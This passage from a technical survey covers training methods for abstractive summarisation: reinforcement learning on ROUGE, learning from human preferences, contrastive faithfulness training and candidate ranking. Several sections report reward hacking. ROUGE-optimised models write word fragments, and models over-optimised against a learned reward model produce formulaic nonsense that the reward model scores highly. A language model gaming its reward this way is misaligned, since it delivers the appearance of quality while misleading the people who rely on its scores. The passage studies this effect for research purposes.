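| Maximum likelihood | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

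The reward-only model gained 3.6 points on ROUGE-L, the metric it was optimising, and lost 2.6 points of readability. Its relevance rating also fell, although relevance is what ROUGE is supposed to measure. A summary of an article about the Bahrain Grand Prix shows how this could happen. It starts with two sentences copied almost word for word and then turns into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the maximum-likelihood summary. The fragments contain words likely to occur in a reference, and ROUGE does not measure whether they form sentences. With ROUGE-2 as the reward, summaries nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

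The mixed loss kept about half the ROUGE-1 gain and received the best human ratings. Paulus and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.9984, leaving the likelihood loss a weight of only 0.0016, but the two losses differ in scale, so the weights do not measure each loss's influence. The mixed model's human ratings were only about 0.3 points higher than those for maximum likelihood, and Paulus and colleagues give no margin of error. The raters also did not judge faithfulness. The mixed model's summary of the same article is fairly readable but includes the claim that the driver Jenson Button "was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which garbles a comparison between two other drivers.

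Later work kept the mixture but changed the reward. For example, *Multi-Perspective Abstractive Answer Summarization* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) included an entailment score in the reward to encourage faithfulness.

### Training on human preferences

If ROUGE is the problem, a reward that follows human judgement more closely should help. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained such a reward for summaries of Reddit posts. Their procedure had three steps, which they repeated as they collected more data:

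1. Sample summaries from several models, including the current one, and ask annotators which of two summaries of a post is better.
2. Train a reward model $r_\phi$ to predict their choices.
3. Train the summariser to maximise the predicted reward, using PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can change the model.

For a preferred summary $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$, the reward model's loss is

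$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^+)-r_\phi(x,y^-)\big),\qquad\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The difference in reward between two summaries therefore predicts the log-odds that annotators will prefer one to the other. A gap of 0.7 predicts that they will prefer the higher-scoring summary by about two to one.

The reward model has seen only certain kinds of summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues penalised the summariser for moving away from the starting model, a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning. If $p_0$ is the starting model's distribution, the full reward is

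$$R(x,y)=r_\phi(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y|x)}{p_0(y|x)}$$

The log-ratio, averaged over the model's own summaries, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. It was 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the average penalty was therefore 0.7, enough to cancel the reward advantage of a summary predicted to be preferred two to one.

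Annotators preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. After Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length, the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred to the references about 65% of the time, although length explained about a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size. Its summaries shared slightly fewer word pairs with the posts than the supervised model's did, so more copying does not explain its advantage. Its ROUGE scores were also slightly lower, so training on ROUGE would have discouraged some of the changes that annotators liked.

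The reward model was good at detecting one kind of intrinsic error. In 97% of cases, it scored the original summary above a version with the participants' roles reversed. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When an annotator improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model gave the shorter version the higher score less than two thirds of the time, while other people preferred it about 76% of the time.

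Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to test a supervised model trained with the same amount of human effort. Their annotators spent thousands of hours comparing summaries, and spending those hours writing good summaries might also have produced a much better model. The experiment shows that learning from preferences can work very well, but not that it is the best use of annotators' time.

### When a higher score means a worse summary

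To test how far they could trust the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models against an earlier version of it, with weaker and weaker penalties, and asked annotators to compare the resulting summaries with the references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, the predicted preference for them kept rising while the annotators' actual preference fell, until the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human judgement.

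The most heavily optimised model, with a KL divergence of about 250, wrote summaries to a bizarre formula. One begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons", and summaries of different posts contain the same "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and end in "pls halp". They still give a rough idea of each post. No annotator would have chosen them, but the reward model's training comparisons contained only ordinary summaries.

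Stiennon and colleagues also tested ROUGE without further training, using a method called best-of-$N$. They drew $N$ summaries from a supervised model, kept the one with the highest score, and increased $N$ up to 2,048. As $N$ grew, human preference for the ROUGE-selected summaries peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, than for those selected by the reward models. Best-of-$N$ changes the output distribution only slightly. Its KL divergence from the supervised model is $\log N-(N-1)/N$, or about 6.6 for 2,048 samples, which is less than half the divergence of the final 6.7-billion-parameter model.

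The ROUGE result matters for calibration because calibration also uses a metric to choose among existing summaries. Selecting the highest-scoring samples can cause over-optimisation even without reinforcement learning. Metrics may also become less informative as models improve. ROUGE agreed with annotators about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from the model trained on preferences.

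### What moving offline gains and loses

Zhao and colleagues argue for calibration partly because it saves computation by not generating text at every training step. Developers can generate and score the candidate summaries in parallel, then reuse the same pool to try many losses and settings. Calibration may still require more summaries than reinforcement learning. Sixteen candidates for each of the 287,113 training articles in CNN/DailyMail would make about 4.6 million, whereas Stiennon and colleagues sampled about one million during reinforcement learning.

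Offline training also needs fewer networks. Stiennon and colleagues used four during reinforcement learning: the summariser, the starting model, the reward model, and a network that predicted future rewards. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser took about 320 GPU-days. Once the candidates are scored, calibration can run with the summariser alone. Its loss compares fixed texts, as in supervised learning, so its gradients do not depend on what the model samples during training. Minimum risk training was already close to this approach, and Zhao and colleagues later tested a version of it with a fixed set of candidates.

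Candidates generated offline become out of date as the model trains. The policy-gradient identity holds for samples from the current model. Applying it to samples from an older model requires weighting each sample by its current probability divided by its old probability, and these weights soon become extreme. If every token in a 50-token summary becomes 10% more probable, the weight is $1.1^{50}$, or about 117. Calibration losses usually omit these weights, so they no longer estimate the gradient of the model's current average score.

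Suppose training on a contrast set makes "reduced" more probable than "raised", but also makes "doubled" more probable. If no candidate contains "doubled", the calibration loss cannot correct this. An online method would eventually sample "doubled", score it and make it less probable. However, a fixed pool never directly rewards the strange texts that a model can produce when it is trained online to maximise the score.

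The closest early evidence on this trade-off comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which compared two summarisers. One learned from a reward model that received new human comparisons as the summariser improved, and the other from a reward model trained only on outputs of the original language model. Annotators preferred the first 71% of the time, and the second often wrote inaccurate summaries. On a simpler task, continuing a text in a given style, the two approaches worked about equally well. This evidence is indirect because both summarisers generated fresh samples during reinforcement learning, and only the second reward model's data were offline. Stiennon and colleagues add that the online model copied heavily from its sources and that its annotators liked copying, so the 71% may partly reflect that preference. In their own work, they collected comparisons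 in large batches and included samples from newer models as training progressed. A developer could refresh a pool of calibration candidates in the same way, but would have to generate and score them again.

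## Teaching models to tell faithful summaries from corrupted ones (2021–2022)

Developers who make bad candidates by corrupting good summaries need no metric to label them. Contrastive learning, which had already worked well on images, can use these examples. It trains a network to give good summaries similar vectors and bad ones vectors that point in other directions. Cao and Wang (2021) used it in *CLIFF* to make news summaries more faithful. They added the contrastive loss to ordinary fine-tuning instead of running a separate calibration stage, but they prepared the examples in advance.

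### Making bad and good examples

Cao and Wang wanted bad examples that resembled real mistakes, so two annotators first marked the errors in 600 summaries that fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS models had generated for XSum and CNN/DailyMail. On XSum, 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's contained an extrinsic error. Over 55% of the intrinsic errors contained a named entity. If an unsupported detail could be confirmed on Wikipedia, the annotators labelled it "world knowledge" rather than an error, so their standard is looser than strict faithfulness.

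The table shows how Cao and Wang made negatives (bad examples) from one XSum article. In the reference summary, a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire is now recuperating well".

| Method | Altered text |
|---|---|
| Entity swap | found emaciated in Bettisfield is now recuperating well |
| Mask-and-fill, entity | found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire is now recuperating well |
| Mask-and-fill, relation | found dead in London is now recuperating well |
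| Regeneration, entity | found emaciated in Nottinghamshire is now at a wildlife centre to recover |
| Regeneration, relation | found in the grounds of a former coal mine [...] in Somerset |
| Low-confidence output | An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

An entity swap replaces a name in the reference summary with another name of the same type from the article. It needs no trained summariser, but it produces only intrinsic errors because the new name always comes from the article.

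Mask-and-fill hides a name and uses BART, without fine-tuning, to fill the gap. BART does not see the article, so it tends to invent something. Cao and Wang sampled three versions for each name and kept those with a name that appeared in neither the article nor the reference. The relation version hides two grammatically linked parts of the sentence instead of one name. Some of these negatives may be too easy for a model to detect, such as the one in which a dead owl is recuperating well.

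In regeneration, a fine-tuned summariser receives the article, plus the reference summary up to a name or relation, and samples the rest. Cao and Wang kept the result as a negative example if it introduced a name or relation found in neither the article nor the reference. These negatives stay closer to the topic, though they still begin with human-written words.

Low-confidence outputs are complete summaries by a fine-tuned model. The annotations had shown that models tend to be less confident when they begin an extrinsic error. In one summary, BART gave a probability of 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City", which was an error, but 0.92 to "Wayne", a correct name that was missing from the article. Cao and Wang therefore kept summaries in which the first token of a name or number had a probability below 0.21. Measured against the human annotations, this rule reached an F1 of 74 on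 XSum but only 40 on CNN/DailyMail, so on the second dataset it must have labelled many sound summaries as faulty or missed many faulty ones.

Cao and Wang used the reference and a paraphrase of it as the good examples, or positives. They made the paraphrase by translating the reference into German and back, which preserved the meaning better than replacing individual words. They discarded paraphrases that introduced new names or altered quotations, which left paraphrases for about 89% of XSum's training articles and 32% of CNN/DailyMail's. Adams and colleagues found that general paraphrasing models did poorly on scientific text, so they wrote ten paraphrases themselves and gave them to GPT-3, a large language model, as examples to follow.

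Using reference summaries as positives is risky on XSum, where Maynez and colleagues had found unsupported content in 76.9% of the references. A paraphrase of a reference repeats that content. Contrastive training may then teach a model to prefer a journalist's unsupported additions to a machine's, which could make the model's own additions more accurate without making its summaries strictly faithful to the source.

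### The loss on summary vectors

To obtain a vector for a summary, the model processes the article and then the summary, as in ordinary training. The decoder, the part of the network that writes the summary, computes a vector for each token. Cao and Wang average the vectors from its last layer and pass the average through a small additional network. If $P$ is the set of positives for an article, $N$ the set of negatives, and $h_i$ the vector for summary $y_i$, the loss is

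$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}=-\frac{1}{\binom{|P|}{2}}\sum_{\substack{y_i,y_j\in P\\ y_i\neq y_j}}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{y_k\in P\cup N,\;y_k\neq y_i}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. A low temperature $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. The denominator includes every negative and every positive except $y_i$. The formula needs at least two positives, so, read literally, it gives no training signal for the CNN/DailyMail articles that have no paraphrase.

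Suppose an article has two positives with a similarity of 0.8, and two negatives with similarities of 0.7 and 0.5 to the first positive. With $\tau=0.1$, the term for that positive is

$$-\log\frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{7}+e^{5}}=-\log\frac{2981}{2981+1097+148}\approx 0.35$$

If the nearer negative moves to 0.78, $e^{7}$ becomes $e^{7.8}$, or 2,441, and the loss rises to about 0.63. The larger a negative's share of the denominator, the more strongly training pushes it away. The nearer negative's share is 26% at 0.7 and 44% at 0.78, about seven and sixteen times the share of the negative at 0.5. Most of the training signal therefore comes from negatives that resemble the positives, and an obviously wrong summary contributes little.

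This effect depends heavily on the temperature. Cao and Wang set $\tau$ to 1.0, where the same move raises the loss only from 0.97 to 1.00 and the nearer negative is pushed away only 1.3 times as strongly as the other. At that setting the loss hardly favours hard negatives, so the developer's choice of examples matters more. A negative counts as hard here if its vector is close to those of the positives, even if the model assigns the text a lower probability than a good summary.

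Adams and colleagues print the loss with only the negatives in the denominator. In the example with $\tau=0.1$, that version gives −0.87 instead of 0.35. Its pressure to bring the positives together stays constant, whereas the pressure in CLIFF's version weakens as the positives become easier to distinguish from the negatives.

CLIFF adds this loss to the maximum-likelihood loss with equal weight, using five randomly chosen negatives per article on XSum and four on CNN/DailyMail. Averaging all token vectors worked slightly better overall than using only the last token or the names. Without the small additional network, the models wrote more repetitive and nonsensical text.

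### How well CLIFF worked

Cao and Wang evaluated the models mainly with QuestEval, which combines two question-answering scores. One measures whether the article supports the summary. The other measures whether the summary answers questions about the article, so summaries that cover more of the article's content also tend to score higher. The table compares different types of negative examples, including summaries of unrelated articles in the same training batch.

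| Negatives | BART, XSum | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, XSum | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (maximum likelihood) | 33.09 | 50.94 | 32.50 | 50.21 |
| Unrelated summaries | 33.18 | 50.99 | 32.64 | 51.03 |
| Entity swap | 33.30 | 51.05 | 33.09 | 51.16 |
| Mask-and-fill, entity | 33.32 | 50.98 | 33.09 | 51.13 |
| Mask-and-fill, relation | 33.35 | 51.03 | 33.06 | 51.17 |
| Regeneration, entity | 33.15 | 51.04 | 33.09 | 50.99 |
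| Regeneration, relation | 33.22 | 50.96 | 33.16 | 51.16 |
| Low-confidence output | 33.35 | 51.05 | 33.21 | 50.85 |

Every kind of negative improved on maximum likelihood, but by less than one point. Low-confidence outputs were best or tied for best in three columns and worst among the negatives in the fourth. That may be partly because BART generated the low-confidence summaries even when PEGASUS was the model in training. Combining kinds of negatives helped BART on CNN/DailyMail, where low-confidence outputs plus entity swaps reached 51.32.

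The comparison with unrelated summaries raises more doubt about the method. For PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, unrelated summaries produced 0.82 of the best gain of 0.96 points. A model can tell a summary of this article from a summary of another without checking any facts, so much of that gain may have little to do with imitating errors.

Cao and Wang also tested a separate model that corrects finished summaries. It scored 33.12 on XSum with BART, almost the same as maximum likelihood. Training only on references without detected errors lowered the score to 32.25 and ROUGE-L from 37.14 to 30.35. CLIFF with low-confidence outputs had a ROUGE-L of 36.19.

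They also tested unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of each token in a negative by minimising

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\big(1-p_\theta(y_t|y_{<t},x)\big)$$

CLIFF scored higher on QuestEval than unlikelihood training in 23 of 28 comparisons that used the same negatives. Unlikelihood training also penalises the correct words in a negative summary. In the sentence about Bettisfield, every word except the place name also occurs in the reference, so the unlikelihood loss lowers the probabilities of many of the words that the likelihood loss raises.

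Three people then compared BART's summaries of 100 articles from each dataset with those of the maximum-likelihood model. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which the new summary was more or less factual. The rest were ties.

| Method | XSum: more | XSum: less | CNN/DailyMail: more | CNN/DailyMail: less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among beams by entailment | 23.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0.7 |
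| Unlikelihood, mask-and-fill | 26.3 | 11.7 | 17.3 | 3.0 |
| CLIFF, unrelated summaries | 21.7 | 10.3 | 20.7 | 2.3 |
| CLIFF, low-confidence outputs | 31.3 | 7.0 | 20.0 | 2.3 |

These results are stronger evidence for CLIFF than the small QuestEval gains. Realistic negatives clearly beat unrelated ones on XSum, although there was no real difference on CNN/DailyMail. The judges also found that CLIFF more often replaced a wrong detail with the right one, whereas the other methods more often deleted it. However, the judges accepted facts they could confirm on Wikipedia, and on XSum they rated CLIFF's summaries less informative than the baseline's in 13.0% of cases and more informative in 8.7%.

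Choosing among BART's beams with FactCC, an entailment-based scorer, did surprisingly well on XSum, given that its QuestEval score, 32.95, was below maximum likelihood's. It worsened summaries less often than CLIFF did, and it left the summariser unchanged. QuestEval is therefore too unreliable to show which remedy works best. Li and colleagues report that its correlation with human judgements on XSum was 0.33 in one benchmark and 0.07 in another.

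### Sampled, corrected and error-specific examples

Other researchers obtained their examples differently, or used them at a different stage. Nan and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering*, sampled summaries from the model and used those with low scores as negatives. They scored them with QUALS, a faster question-answering check in which one network generates a question $q$ and its answer $a$ together. For $M$ pairs generated from a summary $y$ of a source $x$, Li and colleagues give the score as

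$$\mathrm{QUALS}(x,y)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{(q,a)}\big(LL_x(q,a)-LL_y(q,a)\big)$$

where $LL_x$ and $LL_y$ are the average log-likelihoods of the pair given the source and given the summary. If a summary wrongly has a drug raising deaths, a pair about the rise is probable given the summary but improbable given the source, so the score falls. The contrastive loss then acts on the likelihoods of whole summaries, not on their vectors. Nan and colleagues report that this improved factual consistency, and even the overall quality of the summaries, according to both automatic metrics and human evaluation.

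Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, left the summariser alone and corrected what it wrote. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Find names and quantities in the summary that do not appear in the source.
2. Make alternative summaries by substituting names or quantities of the same type from the source.
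3. Score the original and the alternatives with a classifier, and keep the best.

Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell reference summaries from copies with swapped entities. They used only references whose names and quantities all appeared in the source, which avoids some of the faulty positive examples in CLIFF. Their procedure changed 13.3% of BART's XSum summaries. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, the faithful share rose from 23.8% to 59.5%. If the sample is representative, the faithful share of all summaries rose by about five percentage points.

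The corrections also replaced some extrinsic errors with intrinsic ones. In the sample, extrinsic errors fell from 71.7% to 9.2%, but intrinsic errors rose from 1.7% to 29.1%. One summary correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, a number missing from the article, and the procedure changed it to 39. The article contained no correct replacement, but the classifier scored a wrong one higher than the original, even though it had been trained on this type of substitution.

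In *CONFIT*, Tang, Nair and colleagues (2021) designed negatives around the mistakes that models make when they summarise conversations. They sorted the errors in existing models' summaries into eight types, including wrong references, such as "Darlene asked Mohit" when Mohit had asked Darlene. They made some negatives by swapping nouns or verbs in the reference summary, and others by damaging the dialogue and having a model summarise it. For example, they deleted 30% of the dialogue's sentences to imitate missing information, or masked its numbers to imitate wrong dates and quantities.

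On SAMSum, a dataset of chat conversations, the share of BART's summaries with a wrong reference fell from 37% to 17%, and the average faithfulness rating rose from 5.54 to 7.25 out of 10. Six of the seven annotators were co-authors of the paper, although they did not know which model had written each summary. Tang and colleagues also added a second loss that trains the model to recognise whether two pieces of text come from the same speaker. They credit this loss with much of the fall in wrong references, so the gain does not measure the effect of the negatives alone. On a sample of 20 meetings, wrong references fell only from 35% to 30%.

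### Whether synthetic errors resemble real ones

A summariser gains little from negatives it can already recognise. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) reports how accurately ten language models distinguish consistent summaries from different kinds of inconsistent ones. FLAN-T5-xxl was 63.7% accurate on real errors made by summarisers, but 87.1% and 87.3% accurate on two sets of synthetic errors. One of these sets was easier than the real errors for all ten models. The other, which uses rule-based changes such as swapped names and numbers, was easier for seven. GPT-J was one of the exceptions, with 75.4% accuracy on real errors and 74.0% on the rule-based ones.

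A detector trained on synthetic errors may also miss most real ones. FactCC learned to detect unfaithful summaries from rule-based corruptions. Cao and Wang compared its scores with their annotations on XSum. A good metric should have a strongly negative correlation with the share of erroneous tokens, but FactCC's was −0.02, compared with −0.43 for QuestEval. FactCC did somewhat better on CNN/DailyMail, at −0.13.

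It is less clear how much realistic negatives matter for training a summariser. With BART on XSum, CLIFF's QuestEval score was almost the same with entity swaps (33.30) as with real low-confidence outputs (33.35). The human judges did not rate CLIFF with synthetic negatives, and they might have noticed a difference that QuestEval did not detect. Adams and colleagues later found that negatives the model was more likely to generate worked better, which suggests that realism helps.

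### From separate vectors to different summaries

A more basic objection is that CLIFF's contrastive loss does not include the probability of any summary. Decoding chooses tokens by their probabilities and does not use the small additional network that produces the summary vectors. In principle, this network could learn to separate good summaries from bad ones while the model continued to generate bad ones. Cao and Wang expect the loss to raise the probability of positives and lower that of negatives, but it can do so only indirectly, by changing the decoder's parameters. *CO2Sum* (2021) applies contrastive losses to both the encoder, which reads the source, and the decoder, but the encoder loss affects the choice of words even less directly.

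Zhu, Lau and Qi (2024), in *Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models*, compared CLIFF's loss with one that acts directly on likelihood. They had GPT-3.5 write three faithful summaries of each dialogue and then introduce errors into them. If $S(y)$ is the length-normalised log-likelihood of a summary, the alternative loss is

$$\max\Big\{0,\;\theta+\max_{y\in N}S(y)-\min_{y\in P}S(y)\Big\}$$

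The loss is zero only when the least probable positive exceeds the most probable negative by at least $\theta$. With $\theta=0.1$, a positive at −0.6 and a negative at −0.5 give a loss of 0.2.

Despite its indirectness, CLIFF's loss did better in ten of the twelve comparisons Zhu and colleagues made across three models, two datasets and two automatic measures of consistency. It tied in one and did worse in one. This weakens the objection, but Zhu and colleagues used no human ratings, and they used one of the two measures to choose which saved version of each model to test.

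The faithful summaries from GPT-3.5 may have mattered more than either contrastive loss. On DialogSum, a set of everyday conversations, BART's AlignScore rose from 0.80 to 0.93 when Zhu and colleagues added these summaries to the training targets. Neither loss improved on that. For Flan-T5 on SAMSum, the extra targets raised the score from 0.82 to 0.88, and CLIFF's loss raised it further, to 0.91. Negatives can therefore help, but an experiment that also introduces better positives may overstate the benefit of the negatives.

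All these comparisons are based on the summaries a model generates. A more direct test of the objection would be to count how often the trained model assigns a higher probability to a faithful summary than to a corrupted one, as Liu and colleagues did for summaries with high and low ROUGE scores.

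## Training models to rank their own outputs (2021–2022)

Ranking methods take their training examples from a summariser's own output and sort them by a metric. Training uses only the order, so no candidate has to be labelled good or bad. SimCLS, the earliest of the three methods described here, trains a second network to rank the candidates. BRIO trains the summariser itself to rank them, which directly changes the probabilities used in decoding. SLiC treats this training as a general third stage, after pretraining and fine-tuning, and compares several ways of doing it.

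### SimCLS: a second network that chooses

BART can often generate a much better summary than the one it ranks first. *SimCLS* (Liu and Liu, 2021) used diverse beam search to generate 16 candidate summaries for each CNN/DailyMail article. Always picking the candidate with the best ROUGE would give a ROUGE-1 of 54.36, while picking at random would give 43.98, barely below the 44.39 of BART's ordinary output.

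Picking by ROUGE requires a reference, which a new article does not have. Liu and Liu therefore trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict the order from the article and the candidates alone. RoBERTa turns the article and each candidate into vectors, and the candidate's score $h$ is the cosine similarity between its vector and the article's. If $y_1,\dots,y_n$ are the candidates from highest to lowest ROUGE and $y^*$ is the reference, the loss is

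$$\sum_i\max\big(0,\,h(x,y_i)-h(x,y^*)\big)+\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\,h(x,y_j)-h(x,y_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

The first sum penalises any candidate that scores above the reference. The second penalises a worse candidate unless it scores below a better one by at least $\lambda$ times the difference in their ranks. Liu and Liu set $\lambda$ to 0.01. *COLO* (2022) describes SimCLS as the abstractive version of MatchSum, which reranked extractive summaries.

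SimCLS raised ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail from 44.39 to 46.67, which is 23% of the gain possible from always choosing the best candidate. Its summaries also drew less heavily on the opening sentences of long articles. On XSum, with PEGASUS as the summariser, it raised ROUGE-1 only from 47.10 to 47.61, about 10% of the possible gain. Liu and Liu suggest that single-sentence candidates differ too little in meaning for the choice between them to matter much.

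A separate ranker has to run on a full set of candidates for every new article, and it cannot improve the candidates, so if all 16 misstate the finding, the summary it picks will too.

### BRIO: the summariser as its own ranker

Liu and Liu also worked on BRIO, which drops the second network and uses the probability the summariser itself gives each text as the ranking score. Following the usual calibration procedure, Liu and colleagues generated 16 candidates for each training article from a fine-tuned BART or PEGASUS, again with diverse beam search, and sorted them by ROUGE. The summariser then scored each candidate by its length-normalised log-likelihood, and training reduced a ranking loss on these scores plus the likelihood loss on the reference.

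The score of a candidate $y$ with $|y|$ tokens is

$$f(y)=\frac{1}{|y|^{\alpha}}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log p_\theta(y_t|y_{<t},x)$$

With $\alpha=1$ the score is the average log-probability per token. Liu and colleagues used the exponents from the models' original beam search, 0.6 for XSum and 2.0 for CNN/DailyMail. An exponent of 2 favours long summaries. For example, a 60-token summary with an average log-probability of −0.5 scores −30/3,600, or −0.0083, and a 50-token summary with an average of −0.45 scores −22.5/2,500, or −0.0090, so the longer summary ranks higher although its tokens are less probable on average.

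The ranking loss has the same form as the second sum in SimCLS, with $f$ in place of $h$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}=\sum_{i<j}\max\big(0,\,f(y_j)-f(y_i)+(j-i)\lambda\big)$$

Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs. On CNN/DailyMail, $\lambda$ was 0.001, so the best candidate has to score 0.015 above the worst before their pair stops contributing to the loss. That gap is large for two 60-token summaries. If the best has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token, the worst must average −1.4 or less, so its typical token probability is at most 25%, compared with 61% for the best.

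### The loss on four candidates

Suppose an article has four candidates, A to D, ranked from best to worst by ROUGE. The summariser scores them −0.62, −0.55, −0.70 and −0.58, and the margin is 0.01 per rank. Three of the six pairs violate their margin:

- A and B: −0.55 + 0.62 + 0.01 = 0.08
- A and D: −0.58 + 0.62 + 0.03 = 0.07
- C and D: −0.58 + 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.13

The other three pairs contribute nothing, so the loss is 0.28. Each violated pair pushes its better member's score up and its worse member's score down with equal force, however large the violation. A is the better member of two violated pairs, and D is the worse member of two. The last column of the table shows what would happen if an update could move each score separately, by 0.02 for every push.

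| Candidate | Score | Net pushes | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (best) | −0.62 | +2 | −0.58 |
| B | −0.55 | −1 | −0.57 |
| C | −0.70 | +1 | −0.68 |
| D (worst) | −0.58 | −2 | −0.62 |

The loss falls to 0.09. The update lowers the score of B, the second-best candidate, because B scored above A. It raises the score of C, the third-best, because C scored below D. In a real network, the four scores depend on shared parameters, so they would not move this neatly, but the directions are the same.

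The loss therefore does not measure whether C is a good summary. If C contains one false claim and D contains two, the update still makes C more probable. CLIFF's loss would have treated both as negatives. A ranking can use finer distinctions than a split into good and bad, but it sets no minimum standard for an acceptable summary.

### Why the likelihood loss stays

The ranking loss depends only on differences between scores. If every score in the example fell by 2, the loss would still be 0.28, even though the typical token probability would drop from about 54% to 7%. The missing probability would go to texts outside the candidate set, and the ranking loss does not control which ones. The ranking loss also compares whole candidates, whereas decoding chooses one token at a time.

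Liu and colleagues found that a model trained on the ranking loss alone could still rank summaries but could no longer write them. Their combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MLE}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{rank}}$$

The likelihood term keeps the reference probable, token by token, and so limits how far the model can drift. Adams and colleagues likewise describe it as a regulariser, a term that restrains training. ROUGE-1 on CNN/DailyMail varied with the weight $\gamma$ as follows:

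| Weight $\gamma$ | 0 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 44.29 | 45.08 | 46.01 | 47.22 | 47.78 | 46.83 |

A weight of 100 is less extreme than it looks, because the score is divided by the square of the summary's length. In a 60-token summary, a change in one token's log-probability changes the score by only 1/3,600 as much. Performance fell at weights above 100, presumably because the likelihood term was then too weak to preserve the model's ability to write.

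### How much BRIO gained

The table gives ROUGE-1 on the test sets. "BRIO as ranker" is trained on the ranking loss alone and chooses among the original summariser's candidates. "BRIO as writer" is trained on the combined loss and writes its own summaries.

| | CNN/DailyMail | XSum | New York Times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.29 | 47.46 | 55.78 |
| SimCLS | 46.67 | 47.61 | – |
| BRIO as ranker | 47.28 | 48.13 | 55.98 |
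| BRIO as writer | 47.78 | 49.07 | 57.75 |

BRIO selected better summaries from a set of candidates than SimCLS did, which Liu and colleagues attribute to using the same architecture for generation and ranking. It performed better still when generating summaries itself, and used this way it needs no candidate set at test time.

The model also became better at ranking. It preferred the best of BART's candidates to the worst in 79.63% of cases. Its rank correlation with ROUGE was 0.184 on its own 16 candidates, compared with 0.047 for BART on BART's candidates. When both models ranked the same candidates from PEGASUS, the correlation rose from BART's 0.12 to 0.28. These are clear improvements, but a correlation of 0.184 is still weak. Telling the best candidate from the worst is much easier than ordering all 16.

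Widening the beam from 4 to 100 steadily raised BRIO's ROUGE-1 from 47.78 to 48.23, but lowered BART's by 1.5 points. This is good evidence that BRIO's training changed the probabilities throughout the region that beam search explores, rather than only improving the top result.

The model also became better calibrated in the statistical sense, though it remained overconfident. On CNN/DailyMail, its average confidence in its tokens fell from 0.74 to 0.67, while their accuracy against the reference rose from 0.37 to 0.43.

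The phrase "click here" appeared 96 times in BART's test summaries and never in BRIO's. Few references contain the phrase, so candidates with it rarely get a high ROUGE score, and training made them less probable. Ranking removed this fault, learned from the references, because it was rare in them. If most references included an unsupported detail, candidates without it would usually rank lower, and the same procedure would make the model more likely to include it.

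Training on only 100 CNN/DailyMail articles achieved 44% of the full gain in ROUGE-1, raising it to 45.81, although Liu and colleagues also used 1,000 validation articles to choose the settings. On XSum, they needed at least 1,000 training articles to beat PEGASUS, and reached 47.95.

### A second round of candidates

To measure the effect of a fixed pool going out of date, Liu and colleagues generated new candidates with the trained model and trained it again. ROUGE-1 rose from 47.78 to 48.01, so most of the benefit had come from the first pool.

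Lam, Pham and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in *Abstractive Text Summarization Using the BRIO Training Paradigm* with smaller models, 6 candidates per article and a single 16-gigabyte processor. The table gives their ROUGE-1 scores. They assembled VieSum, a collection of Vietnamese news articles. BARTpho and ViT5 are Vietnamese counterparts of BART and of T5, another pretrained text-generation model.

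| Model and dataset | Before BRIO | After BRIO | After further rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, CNN/DailyMail | 42.53 | 46.40 | 46.55 |
| T5, CNN/DailyMail | 41.02 | 44.03 | 45.24 |
| BARTpho, VieSum | 57.94 | 59.12 | 60.53 |
| ViT5, VieSum | 57.75 | 59.50 | 60.90 |

Lam and colleagues report that the scores hardly changed after about two rounds, but both Vietnamese models gained 1.4 points from further rounds, about as much as from the initial training with BRIO. Each stage trained for only one epoch (one pass through the data), so some of this gain may come from extra training rather than fresher candidates.

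On another Vietnamese news dataset, VNDS, BRIO lowered ViT5's ROUGE-1 from about 61.9 to 59.37. Lam and colleagues could not explain the drop, and they also suggested that ROUGE may be unfair to BRIO models because their summaries depend less on the references. This suggestion is hard to accept because BRIO training ranks candidates by their ROUGE scores against those same references.

### Whether a second metric rules out exploitation

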